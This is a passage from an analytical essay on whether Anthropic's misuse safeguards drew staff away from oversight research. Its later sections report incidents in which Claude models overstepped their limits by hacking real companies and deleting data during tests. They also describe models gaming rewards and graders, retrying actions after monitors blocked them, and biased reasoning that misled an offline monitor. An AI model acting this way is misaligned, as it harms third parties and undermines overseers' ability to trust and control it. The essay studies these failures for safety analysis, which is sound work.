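The importance of a 1.4-fold effect depends on how likely an attack was without AI. Suppose that, without AI, novices have a one in 1,000 chance each year of carrying out an attack that kills a million people (an invented figure), which is 1,000 expected deaths a year. If models made success 1.4 times as likely, they would add 400 expected deaths a year. The ends of the researchers' interval correspond to 260 fewer deaths and 1,620 more. If the starting chance were one in a million, a 1.4-fold increase would add 0.4 expected deaths a year.

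The calculation wrongly treats the effect on one laboratory task as the effect on a whole attack, but it shows why the trial couldn't settle the dispute. Someone who accepted all the trial's results could still want a large safeguards team if they already believed that novices were close to causing a disaster, or could send the staff to oversight research if they thought that very few people would ever attempt an attack.

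The trial also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to activate its protections, because the policy required them unless the company could show that the risk was low. By February 2026, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can prove neither, which he expects to last a long time. If doubt alone triggers the protections, people have to maintain them for as long as the doubt continues. It is easy to justify a short project on that basis, but much harder to justify years of work by people other safety projects need.

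### Which arguments have aged

The trial's models were soon out of date. In the June 2026 system card (a report on safety tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it had not crossed the company's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and no one appears to have published a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues with 2026 models. But the assessment makes the 2025 results a poor guide to what an unprotected model could do a year later.

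Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5 also concerned different people from the trial, which tested novices. A moderately good filter might stop novices because they wouldn't know how to get around it. A well-resourced group could pay someone to spend 50 hours looking for a jailbreak, or run an open model on its own computers. If the danger now comes more from such groups, the safeguards have more harm to prevent, but each layer is less likely to stop them. The case for research on stronger defences has probably improved more than the case for maintaining ordinary ones.

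The critics predicted that protection would come to take few resources. They were right about computing, which was a minor cost by 2026, but less accurate about labor, since Anthropic's staff still had to spend weeks refining the crude biology filter on Fable 5.

Much of that later work on Fable 5 made the model more useful, because the crude filter was already stopping the dangerous questions. It may also have had some safety value, since customers who are constantly blocked will press a company to weaken its filter or will move to a less careful competitor. But companies have a strong commercial reason to pay for this work, and skilled engineers with no safety background can do much of it, so the case for assigning it to people who could be doing oversight research is weak.

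The defenders' argument that misuse was the more immediate danger has weakened, although misuse has become more serious. In 2025 they could say that customers might already be seeking weapons, while misaligned models might cause harm in the future. The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made misalignment a present problem for companies, with victims outside the developer, though the attack was nothing like a mass-casualty event. A manager choosing between misuse safeguards and oversight research in late 2026 could no longer assume that the research could wait.

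The argument about timing was probably strongest in early 2025, when Anthropic had no classifier it could use in a product and expected its next models to need one. Experienced researchers were inventing a defence that other companies could learn from. A year later, the basic design had worked and most of the remaining work was upkeep, so there was much less reason to assign the same researchers to it, except where a more capable model or a new kind of attack required another invention.

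## Whether oversight research lost people

People who had been studying how to oversee models spent time on Anthropic's first misuse classifiers instead. Most of the staff who joined this work later seem to have come from elsewhere, including product engineering and the teams that make Claude more capable.

Displacement is the share of new safeguards posts filled by people who would otherwise have done oversight research. Nobody can observe this directly, so it has to be estimated roughly from their earlier publications and jobs. The estimate is most reliable for the small group of researchers who designed the classifiers, and much less reliable for everyone else.

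### The people who designed the classifiers

In July 2023, a reporter sat in on a meeting of Anthropic's alignment team. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, researcher Evan Hubinger described a plan to build a version of Claude that deceived its users. The model would secretly try to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and the team would test whether standard training removed the deception. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who led the meeting, warned Hubinger not to assume that the deception would survive.

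Hubinger's research led to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that standard safety training could fail to remove hidden bad behaviour from a model. Its co-authors included Kaplan, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez. A year later, all five were core contributors to the first Constitutional Classifiers paper.

That paper has more than 40 authors, including 11 core contributors. At least seven of the 11 had already published research on alignment or oversight. They include Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Jerry Wei, who had worked at Google on training models to avoid sycophancy, or echoing their users' opinions. Sharma and Tong had also led a 2023 study of sycophancy. It found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, which creates an oversight problem for a company that trains its models on people's ratings.

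The senior people had similar backgrounds. Perez supervised the first stages of the classifier project with support from Sam Bowman. The two had worked together in 2022 on *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which tested whether people could use an unreliable chatbot to answer questions that neither could answer well alone. Sharma supervised the later stages with support from Leike, Kaplan and Perez. According to a footnote, the project was part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

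Nine of the ten people whom Anthropic named as its Safeguards Research Team in 2025 were authors of the classifier paper. The exception was Erik Jones. How many of the ten had done oversight research depends on what counts:

- On a narrow definition, at least three had: Sharma, Tong and Wei, through their work on sycophancy.
- On a broader definition, at least six had. Euan Ong had studied the internal workings of language models, Jones had built an automated way to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and Ted Sumers had studied how software can learn what people want from what they say.

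Displacement was 0.3 on the narrow count and 0.6 on the broad one, assuming that all of these people, and nobody else on the team, would otherwise have done oversight research. These figures are high, but they represent three to six people.

### How far to trust the count

Several of these researchers had moved towards studying misuse before the classifier project. Sharma, Tong, Mu, Bowman, Perez and Kaplan helped write *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), about attacks that fill a prompt with examples of a model answering dangerous questions. Sharma, Jones and Perez also co-wrote *Best-of-N jailbreaking* (2024), in which an attacker tries many variations of a prompt until one works. Without the classifier project, they might have kept writing papers about jailbreaks.

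This makes 0.6 look too high for the classifier project itself. But Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023, before either of the jailbreak papers came out, so the policy might have drawn some of these people towards misuse earlier. Karnofsky's account gives this some support, since he thinks researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the policy.

Author lists also don't show how many hours people worked. Leike and Kaplan supported Sharma's supervision, which could have taken an hour a week. Many people in the middle of the list only gave feedback or helped with the writing. Counting everyone on the list who had ever studied oversight would produce a large number, but it would be a poor measure of lost research time.

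The method also misses people with no relevant publications. These might include someone who finished a doctorate in 2025 and planned to work on oversight but took a safeguards job instead, or an engineer who had spent years building tools for oversight researchers without writing papers. If safeguards jobs mainly attracted newcomers who would otherwise have gone into oversight, displacement could be considerable even though no established researcher changed fields.

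Not everyone stayed on classifier work. Eight of the 11 core contributors did most of the hands-on work, and only three of those eight (Sharma, Wei and Alwin Peng) appear on the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The other five may have gone back to oversight, started other safeguards projects or left the company. If a researcher spent a year on classifiers and then returned to oversight, the field lost a year of their research, much less than it would have lost from a permanent move.

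The 2026 paper has 29 authors, 14 of whom had not worked on the first. At least one newcomer, Vladimir Mikulik, had a background in alignment. He had helped write a well-known 2019 paper on how a trained model could end up with aims of its own. Hoagy Cunningham, one of the two lead authors, was known for a method of finding interpretable features inside language models. So Anthropic was still using some people with these backgrounds a year after the first paper, although by then most of the credited work was on infrastructure.

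### Hiring from outside the field

Anthropic's 2025 recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, did not ask for safety experience, and its 2026 openings for weapons and fraud specialists were even further from oversight research. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that Anthropic wanted 32 specialists.

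Very few people who could fill these jobs would otherwise have studied how to supervise a model. If Anthropic filled all 32 and none of the recruits would otherwise have done oversight research, displacement across these jobs and the ten-person research team would be 3 to 6 of 42 people, or 7% to 14%. Displacement for the research team alone is 30% to 60%, but oversight research would have lost the same three to six people either way. A low percentage can therefore be misleading when a company hires many staff from unrelated fields.

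Safeguards work might also bring people into oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will take an interest in it. If strong protections against misuse helped Anthropic recruit an oversight researcher who would otherwise have worked on search engines, oversight would gain. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account and gives no figures, but it is at least plausible that some candidates choose employers this way.

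### The engineers reassigned in spring 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) disclosed that about 150 product engineers had temporarily switched to security, reliability and privacy, starting in early April. Product teams had stopped work on most new features.

These engineers moved to security work, so they were not new safeguards staff in the sense of people who run misuse classifiers. Anthropic moved them because its security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than it could strengthen its defences. Its new Mythos model was worth stealing, and its staff were using many more autonomous agents. The projects included blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights or customer data.

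Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security, but Anthropic did not publish how many. They came from pretraining, where a model learns from huge amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning (RL), where it practises tasks and receives a score. Both teams mainly work on making models more capable. Moving their staff to safeguards slows capability research but does not take people from oversight research, except for any RL researchers who were already working on alignment.

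Anthropic described the security drive as "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". The superseded work could have included oversight research, but its post mentions researchers leaving only the pretraining and RL teams.

Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members returned to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. If 150 engineers spent three months on this, they did about 38 person-years of work. Counting them as 150 new security posts would overstate the added staffing by a factor of four in the first year, and by more after that.

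### Too few people to check the training tasks

Oversight research can also fall behind without losing people. An RL environment gives a model a task and scores its work, and if the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to cheat. Finding these flaws is close to oversight research because it determines which behaviour the training rewards.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than staff could check them and fix or remove the flawed ones. Automated monitors flagged possible problems, but a person had to decide on each one. In February, the company had already discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

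In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. The teams responsible for quality and monitoring rebuilt the system. The people who had built the environments, who normally expand a model's training, spent part of that month testing and repairing them so that training wouldn't teach the model to cheat. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing the faults.

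Anthropic blames the backlog on how fast it was creating environments, and doesn't mention losing staff to safeguards. More reviewers might have helped, but some reviewers were wrongly dismissing the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so the company also needed better judgement and clearer rules. Whether oversight is being neglected depends on workload as well as headcount, because a team that loses no one to safeguards still falls behind if its work triples and its size stays the same.

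### The November 2026 reassignments

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). The company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders.

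Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also reports that more than 100 technical employees moved, on top of earlier moves. A CNN report carried by Scripps News says they went to safety, security and alignment. None of the three accounts gives a number for each area, so we don't know how many went to work on misuse. Anthropic could easily publish the breakdown, since its Frontier Safety Roadmap already sets separate aims for security, safeguards and alignment.

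The 100 people are roughly 2% of the company's approximately 5,300 employees. But oversight research is a small field, so even a few of them could matter. If one in ten went to alignment (a hypothetical share), that would be ten people, more than the six members of the original safeguards research team who had any background in oversight.

Engineers who have spent years making training runs faster would not be a like-for-like replacement for oversight researchers, and may need months to learn which alignment experiments are worth doing. But they know how frontier models are trained, which many oversight researchers outside the companies do not. The senior team leaders may be especially useful because they can get other departments to cooperate.

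Anthropic may also move these people back, as it did with the product engineers in the spring. The delay to pretraining was at least six weeks, and someone who works on alignment for only six weeks adds little to the field.

| Group | Number | Where they came from | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Research Team, 2025 | 10 named members | At least 3 had published on oversight, or 6 on a broad definition | Research on misuse and on monitoring |
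| Spring 2026, temporary | About 150 | Product engineering | Security, reliability and privacy |
| Spring 2026, temporary | Not published | Pretraining and RL | Safeguards and security |
| Openings in July 2026 | 32 | Outside recruitment | Preventing weapons work, cybercrime and fraud |
| Before 30 November 2026 | Dozens | Mainly RL, pretraining and inference | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
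| Announced on 30 November 2026 | More than 100 | Technical staff, some of them senior | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |

All the reassignment figures come from Anthropic's own statements. They are strong evidence that the company was not mainly taking staff from oversight in 2026, but they don't cover the staff OpenAI or Google DeepMind assigned to misuse.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

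The best-known loss of an oversight team happened at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to find, within four years, ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

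Work on thresholds is unlikely to have replaced work on oversight at OpenAI. The company had a threshold policy when the team ended in May 2024, having adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. But it did not treat a model as having High biological capability until July 2025, 14 months after the team ended, so it had no urgent need in May 2024 to move oversight researchers to biological safeguards.

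Leike also gave a different explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* recalls that he publicly complained that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. He had also struggled to get enough computing power for his team's research. In the same series of posts, he called for more work on security, monitoring, preparedness and resistance to attacks, as well as on alignment. He would be unlikely to ask for more work on misuse if he thought it had taken people from his team.

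Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar research, so the field kept the oversight leader OpenAI had lost. Within eight months he was a senior author on the misuse classifier paper, though other people did most of the work. If he spent time on classifiers at the expense of oversight, he did so at Anthropic.

### Hiring on the oversight side

Anthropic kept adding to its alignment staff after it activated ASL-3. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining to help design Claude's character and the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. This constitution is separate from the lists of rules used to train the misuse classifiers. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, much of it researching the risks of advanced AI. Helping to decide how a model should behave is alignment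 work, though it is not oversight in the narrow sense of finding and correcting errors.

The Decoder reports that Andrea Vallone later moved from OpenAI to Leike's team at Anthropic. At OpenAI she had founded a research team called Model Policy and, over the previous year, had led work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. That work is at least as close to protecting users as it is to overseeing models, so she may have moved from something like safeguards into alignment, rather than the reverse.

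Two hires can't establish that Anthropic's alignment team grew, but they do rule out a complete halt to alignment recruitment.

In *AGI Safety & Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an August 2024 summary of their work, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far in 2024. These increases imply that the team nearly doubled, to about 1.9 times its original size, in the period when Google DeepMind was preparing and publishing its first threshold policy.

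But some of the team's members worked on oversight and on understanding models' internal workings, while others worked on the Frontier Safety Framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities. If, to use invented numbers, the team grew from 20 to 38 and 15 of the new members did threshold work, oversight would have gained only three people. The published percentages also predate ASL-3 and OpenAI's first High designation, so they don't show how companies divided their staff once the protections had to be ready for a product.

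### Counting papers instead of people

Published papers are another place to look for a loss of oversight researchers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest of its nine categories was research on improving human feedback, which includes much of what this debate calls oversight.

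This is a useful baseline because it ends about ten months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, but it can't show the effect of that work. To measure that effect, someone would have to sort the papers from 2025 and 2026 into the same categories and compare the yearly totals.

The number of papers on each topic would matter more than each topic's share. Suppose companies published 40 oversight papers and 10 on resisting misuse in one period, then 40 and 30 in the next, and no researchers left oversight. Oversight's share of these papers would fall from 80% to 57%. Critics who want oversight to remain the main priority might still object, but misuse research would not have displaced oversight work.

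Companies may also publish less of their best work as it becomes commercially valuable or useful to attackers, and how much they withhold can differ by topic. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers to protect the system. Staff who vet exemptions or investigate fraud produce almost no papers, so counting papers would miss most of the growth in safeguards while recording nearly every researcher who moved. Oversight staff who spend their time checking training environments would be just as hard to count this way.

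### Calculating the net effect

Losing researchers is only one effect of safeguards work on oversight. Some safeguards work may produce methods or tools that help oversight, and this can offset part of the loss. With a few assumptions, the net effect is

*N* × (*t* − *d*)

where *N* is the number of new safeguards posts, *d* is displacement, and *t* is transfer, the value that safeguards work has for oversight as a fraction of the value of the same time spent on oversight. The result is in full-time oversight researchers. A negative result means that oversight lost more than it gained.

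Suppose a company creates 100 safeguards posts. If 30 go to people who would have done oversight research, *d* is 0.3. If an hour of safeguards work contributes a tenth as much to oversight as an hour of oversight research, *t* is 0.1. Then 100 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −20, a net loss to oversight equivalent to 20 researchers. If only five of the posts go to such people, *d* is 0.05 and 100 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 5, a net gain equivalent to five researchers.

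All these values are invented. The evidence on staff origins suggests that *d* was fairly high for the small team that designed Anthropic's classifiers and low for most of the people the company added or moved in 2026. That evidence doesn't provide a value for *t*, and whether *d* is harmful depends on whether it is larger than *t*.

Averages can also be misleading. Suppose that ten of the 100 posts are for researchers, with *d* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.3, and that the other 90 are for analysts and infrastructure engineers, with *d* at 0 and *t* at 0.02. Oversight loses the equivalent of three people through the researchers' posts and gains 1.8 from the other 90, for a net loss of 1.2. If the company then hires another 90 analysts, the formula gives a net gain of 0.6. But six researchers have still left oversight, and it is doubtful that 180 people whose work is barely relevant could make up for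 them.

The formula also treats every displaced researcher as average. If the five people in the earlier example each contributed as much as three average oversight researchers, their loss would count as 15, and the net gain of five would become a net loss of five. This may be the most realistic worry about Anthropic in 2024 and early 2025, because its classifier project relied on some of the company's most experienced alignment researchers, and hiring a hundred fraud analysts later would not have restored their lost research time.

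## Whether safeguards work also helps oversee misaligned models

How much oversight research loses when a researcher moves to safeguards depends on how far the new work also helps with misaligned models.

One commenter on *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* called this kind of transfer the main case for working on safeguards. The commenter thought the methods, policy and politics of safeguards might all carry over to misalignment, but didn't explain how the politics would. Perhaps a company that has already held back a product until its misuse filter was ready would find it easier to hold one back over misalignment.

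The commenter had no strong view on how much an extra person's safeguards work would transfer to misalignment. But they thought someone could reasonably believe it was worth about as much as somewhat thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially if the person deliberately aimed for transfer or built safeguards against misalignment itself. They still advised people worried about misalignment to prefer the alignment team, or other work aimed directly at the problem, unless those people were unusually well suited to safeguards or had found a particularly exciting project in it.

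This advice makes sense if some safeguards projects help a lot with overseeing misaligned models and most help little. Applicants can't be sure which projects they will get. Someone who joins to build monitors for misaligned models might spend the year reducing false alarms on biology questions because customers complain about them.

### What the two jobs share

To catch and stop misuse, a company has to record what its models do, score the records for signs of trouble, pass the worst cases to a reviewer and intervene. It needs much the same tools to catch a misaligned model. In 2025 Anthropic gave its Safeguards Research Team both tasks, expecting that close work with the wider Safeguards organisation would help the team identify early warning signs of misalignment.

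A search that Anthropic described in September 2026 is an example of this overlap. After finding that several of its models had attacked real computer systems during tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing, training and other internal use, for similar cases. A cheap first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, an approach that saves money in the same way as the two-stage misuse classifiers.

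In August, Anthropic also built a classifier to monitor models during tests. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), tries to escape from it or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much like the engineering work of stopping dangerous answers midway.

However, Anthropic had to modify the classifier before using it in training. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so a model that sometimes evades the monitor and scores well may learn to keep evading it. Attackers also learn from a misuse classifier, but not through the company's training, so someone who moved from misuse to this problem would have to learn something new.

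An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog makes a broader argument for building such defences, comparing them to the bumpers that keep a badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. A company would assume that it might build a misaligned model and prepare many largely independent ways to detect and correct the problem early. These include monitoring after release, audits of a model's internal workings and red-teaming of its behaviour. According to the essay, this could almost eliminate the risk of unknowingly putting misaligned models of about human-expert ability in a position to cause severe harm, even without further breakthroughs.

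If that is right, safeguards staff who monitor released models are already building part of the defence against misalignment. But the strategy depends on at least one defence detecting the failure, and a team that is good at spotting questions about weapons may not be good at spotting other kinds of failure.

Working on a live product also gives safeguards staff fast feedback, because customers complain about wrongful blocks and bounty hunters send in jailbreaks. Feedback on serious misalignment is much scarcer. Anthropic's search found four incidents and no others as severe. The four comprised seven runs, or about one run in 69 million transcripts. A team can use ordinary traffic to measure how often a misalignment monitor raises false alarms, but seven runs are too few to estimate well how many attacks it would miss.

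### A weapons request and a wrong research result

Suppose a customer asks Claude how to purify a particular toxin. A biologist can say in advance that a detailed answer would be dangerous, so staff can write a rule and produce training examples. The classifier only has to identify the subject and the level of detail, not the customer's intent or the quality of the recipe.

Suppose a company uses a model to test whether a new training method makes its successor more honest. With either the old method or the new one, the successor answers 700 of 1,000 test questions honestly. With the new method, 200 of the other answers are dishonest and 100 are so evasive that the scoring program can't read them. The program drops those 100, so the model running the experiment reports that honesty has risen from 70% to 78%, although the new method hasn't made the successor more honest. (These figures are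 invented.)

The report contains no forbidden content. Researchers commonly drop unreadable answers, and a tired one might do it by accident. To find the fault, a reviewer has to notice that 100 answers are missing, read some of them and redo the calculation. A misaligned model could deliberately mislead its developer with many results like this without writing a sentence that a misuse classifier would block.

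Training a classifier to find such faults would also be hard, because nobody can label the examples without first checking the research. Staff could plant errors in good experiments and train one on those, much as misuse teams generate artificial attacks. That would help it find the kinds of error they thought to plant.

Some misaligned behaviour is much easier to recognise. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments, most or all of which it could beat by cheating. In later tests, the model gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. An ordinary misuse classifier should catch that, since it classifies what the model writes regardless of the motive. Misuse safeguards should therefore help most when a misaligned model does something that the company already forbids its customers to do.

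### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

Hacking is one of those things, and in 2026 Claude models hacked real organisations. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking ability in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using.

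- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the information in its fictional target, but came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In one, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
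- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. When the command to do so failed, the model broke into a third party's machine.

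The models were running without the cyber classifiers that protect released versions. Anthropic leaves them off in these tests because it can't measure how well a model hacks if a classifier keeps stopping the model. So no misuse classifier failed in these incidents.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis over the next six weeks. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. On 31 August it blamed operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and recklessness, which it described as a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic changed "motivated reasoning" to "biased reasoning". It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based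 only on what Claude said it believed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stressed that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. This is true of how the models reached the internet, but the open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had correctly identified as real.

### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

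Anthropic tested several existing monitors on the transcripts of the three July incidents. The cyber classifiers, from Claude Fable 5 and two later models, are meant to stop customers from using Claude to hack. The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous and contrary to what the user expects. An offline monitor checks transcripts afterwards, mainly for catastrophic sabotage but also for unusual recklessness.

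| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, shown only the model's actions | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model mentioned the harm |

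The misuse classifiers did best, which is good evidence that some safeguards work transfers to overseeing misaligned models. They would have stopped all three attacks, because one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Anthropic had already built these classifiers to guard against misuse by customers, so using them to protect against its own models would have added no development cost.

However, the classifiers were not detecting misalignment. Given the whole transcript, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions for the exercise and before the model had done anything wrong. Even given only the model's actions, they flagged many turns from before the model reached the public internet. They would have blocked the authorised hacking along with the unauthorised hacking, so Anthropic can't simply leave them on during these tests. In an ordinary task, where a model has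 no reason to hack anything, the same flags would be much better evidence that the model was misbehaving.

The auto-mode classifier is closer to a misalignment monitor because it has to account for what the user wanted. It blocked very little of the internal research model's attack, because Anthropic had instructed it not to block intended capture-the-flag activity and the attack looked unusually like a normal exercise. It did better on Mythos 5, but after a refusal Mythos 5 often tried a similar action to get around the block. Anthropic saw only simple workaround attempts and thought the classifier would probably have stopped the attack, but it hadn't done enough testing to measure how often workarounds would succeed.

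The offline monitor missed Mythos 5's attack because it read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But the monitor needed the reasoning to catch the internal research model, because it found nothing wrong with that attack until the model stated the harm explicitly. Based on this small sample, a company would do best to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, although this would produce more false alarms.

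Misuse teams have dealt with a similar problem, since people who write jailbreaks also wrap dangerous requests in stories that make them look harmless. Anthropic concluded that it has to red-team its monitors against biased reasoning, and people who have spent years attacking classifiers should be good at that. But Anthropic found no evidence that any of these models was trying to evade oversight. A model that wrote its reasoning to mislead a monitor might be much harder to catch.

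The results give little evidence about the value of further safeguards work, because work on misuse classifiers includes some tasks that may help oversight and others that don't. Making the cyber classifier harder to get around may also make hacking harder for a misaligned model, but spending the same time letting through more questions from nursing students adds nothing to oversight.

Every transcript in the comparison contained an attack, so the percentages don't show how often the monitors would interrupt innocent work. Anthropic reported that its newest blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably, but it built them after learning of the incidents. METR signed an agreement to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. METR's 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research was separate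 from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### Finding out why the models attacked

Monitors might have stopped the attacks, but Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring doesn't address why a model acts as it does. To study that, it used methods from alignment research. In one, called resampling, researchers return a model to an earlier point in the transcript, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently.

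They found that Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that access was not permitted than to evidence that the company was real. In the unmodified transcript, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of samples. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those samples the model only read, without attacking or changing anything. A forceful note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

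Mythos 5 was more worrying. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the history of the attack, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had been interpreting what it saw in whatever way let it continue. A misuse classifier would have flagged Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 in the same way, although the two models needed different corrections.

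In this research, Anthropic used language models as classifiers to search training records for cases where a model recognised a rule, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the rule. Misuse teams do similar work, but they monitor customers' conduct rather than the model's. The classifiers flagged about 2–4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged cases, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. In another flagged case, the model worked out that the right answer was 7 but answered 6 because it thought the answer key probably had 6.

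That wrong answer is a small version of the misleading honesty experiment, and the classifier could catch it because the model had written down what it was doing. Without the written reasoning, it would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic had described biased reasoning in earlier models but hadn't measured it closely across training runs until it investigated the incidents. Its classifiers then showed how often the milder forms occurred, but Anthropic couldn't tell how closely those were related to what Mythos 5 did in the attack, and it found no single root cause.

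Its clearest lead came from two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained differently. Anthropic trained one on some early "alignment environments", such as tasks that had become impossible, where it rewarded the model only for accepting failure and stopping. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release.

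After the incidents, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through its training and trained it further with a larger set of these environments. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The median was 2 for the new copy and 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the environments out. At the time, it had little evidence that they would help and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Work on misuse classifiers would not have settled whether the environments helped, because that required training models with and without them and comparing how the models behaved.

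## How outside reviewers judged company priorities

Most outside reviewers concluded that frontier AI companies were doing too little to make their models safe. Few asked how the companies divided safety staff between safeguards and oversight research, and those who did got almost no numbers.

Complaints about a company's safety work can mean different things. Suppose a company has 60 people on safeguards and 40 on oversight research (invented figures). A tester who breaks its misuse filter in an afternoon may complain that the safeguards are too weak. A reviewer who thinks the company could afford 300 safety staff may complain that it spends too little on safety overall. A third critic, who would move 20 people from filters to oversight, objects to how the company divides its effort. Acting on the tester's complaint might take people away from oversight. The number of complaints therefore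 doesn't tell us much about whether safeguards work is displacing oversight research.

### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, which contain 37 indicators between them. These are the results for five of the companies:

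| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

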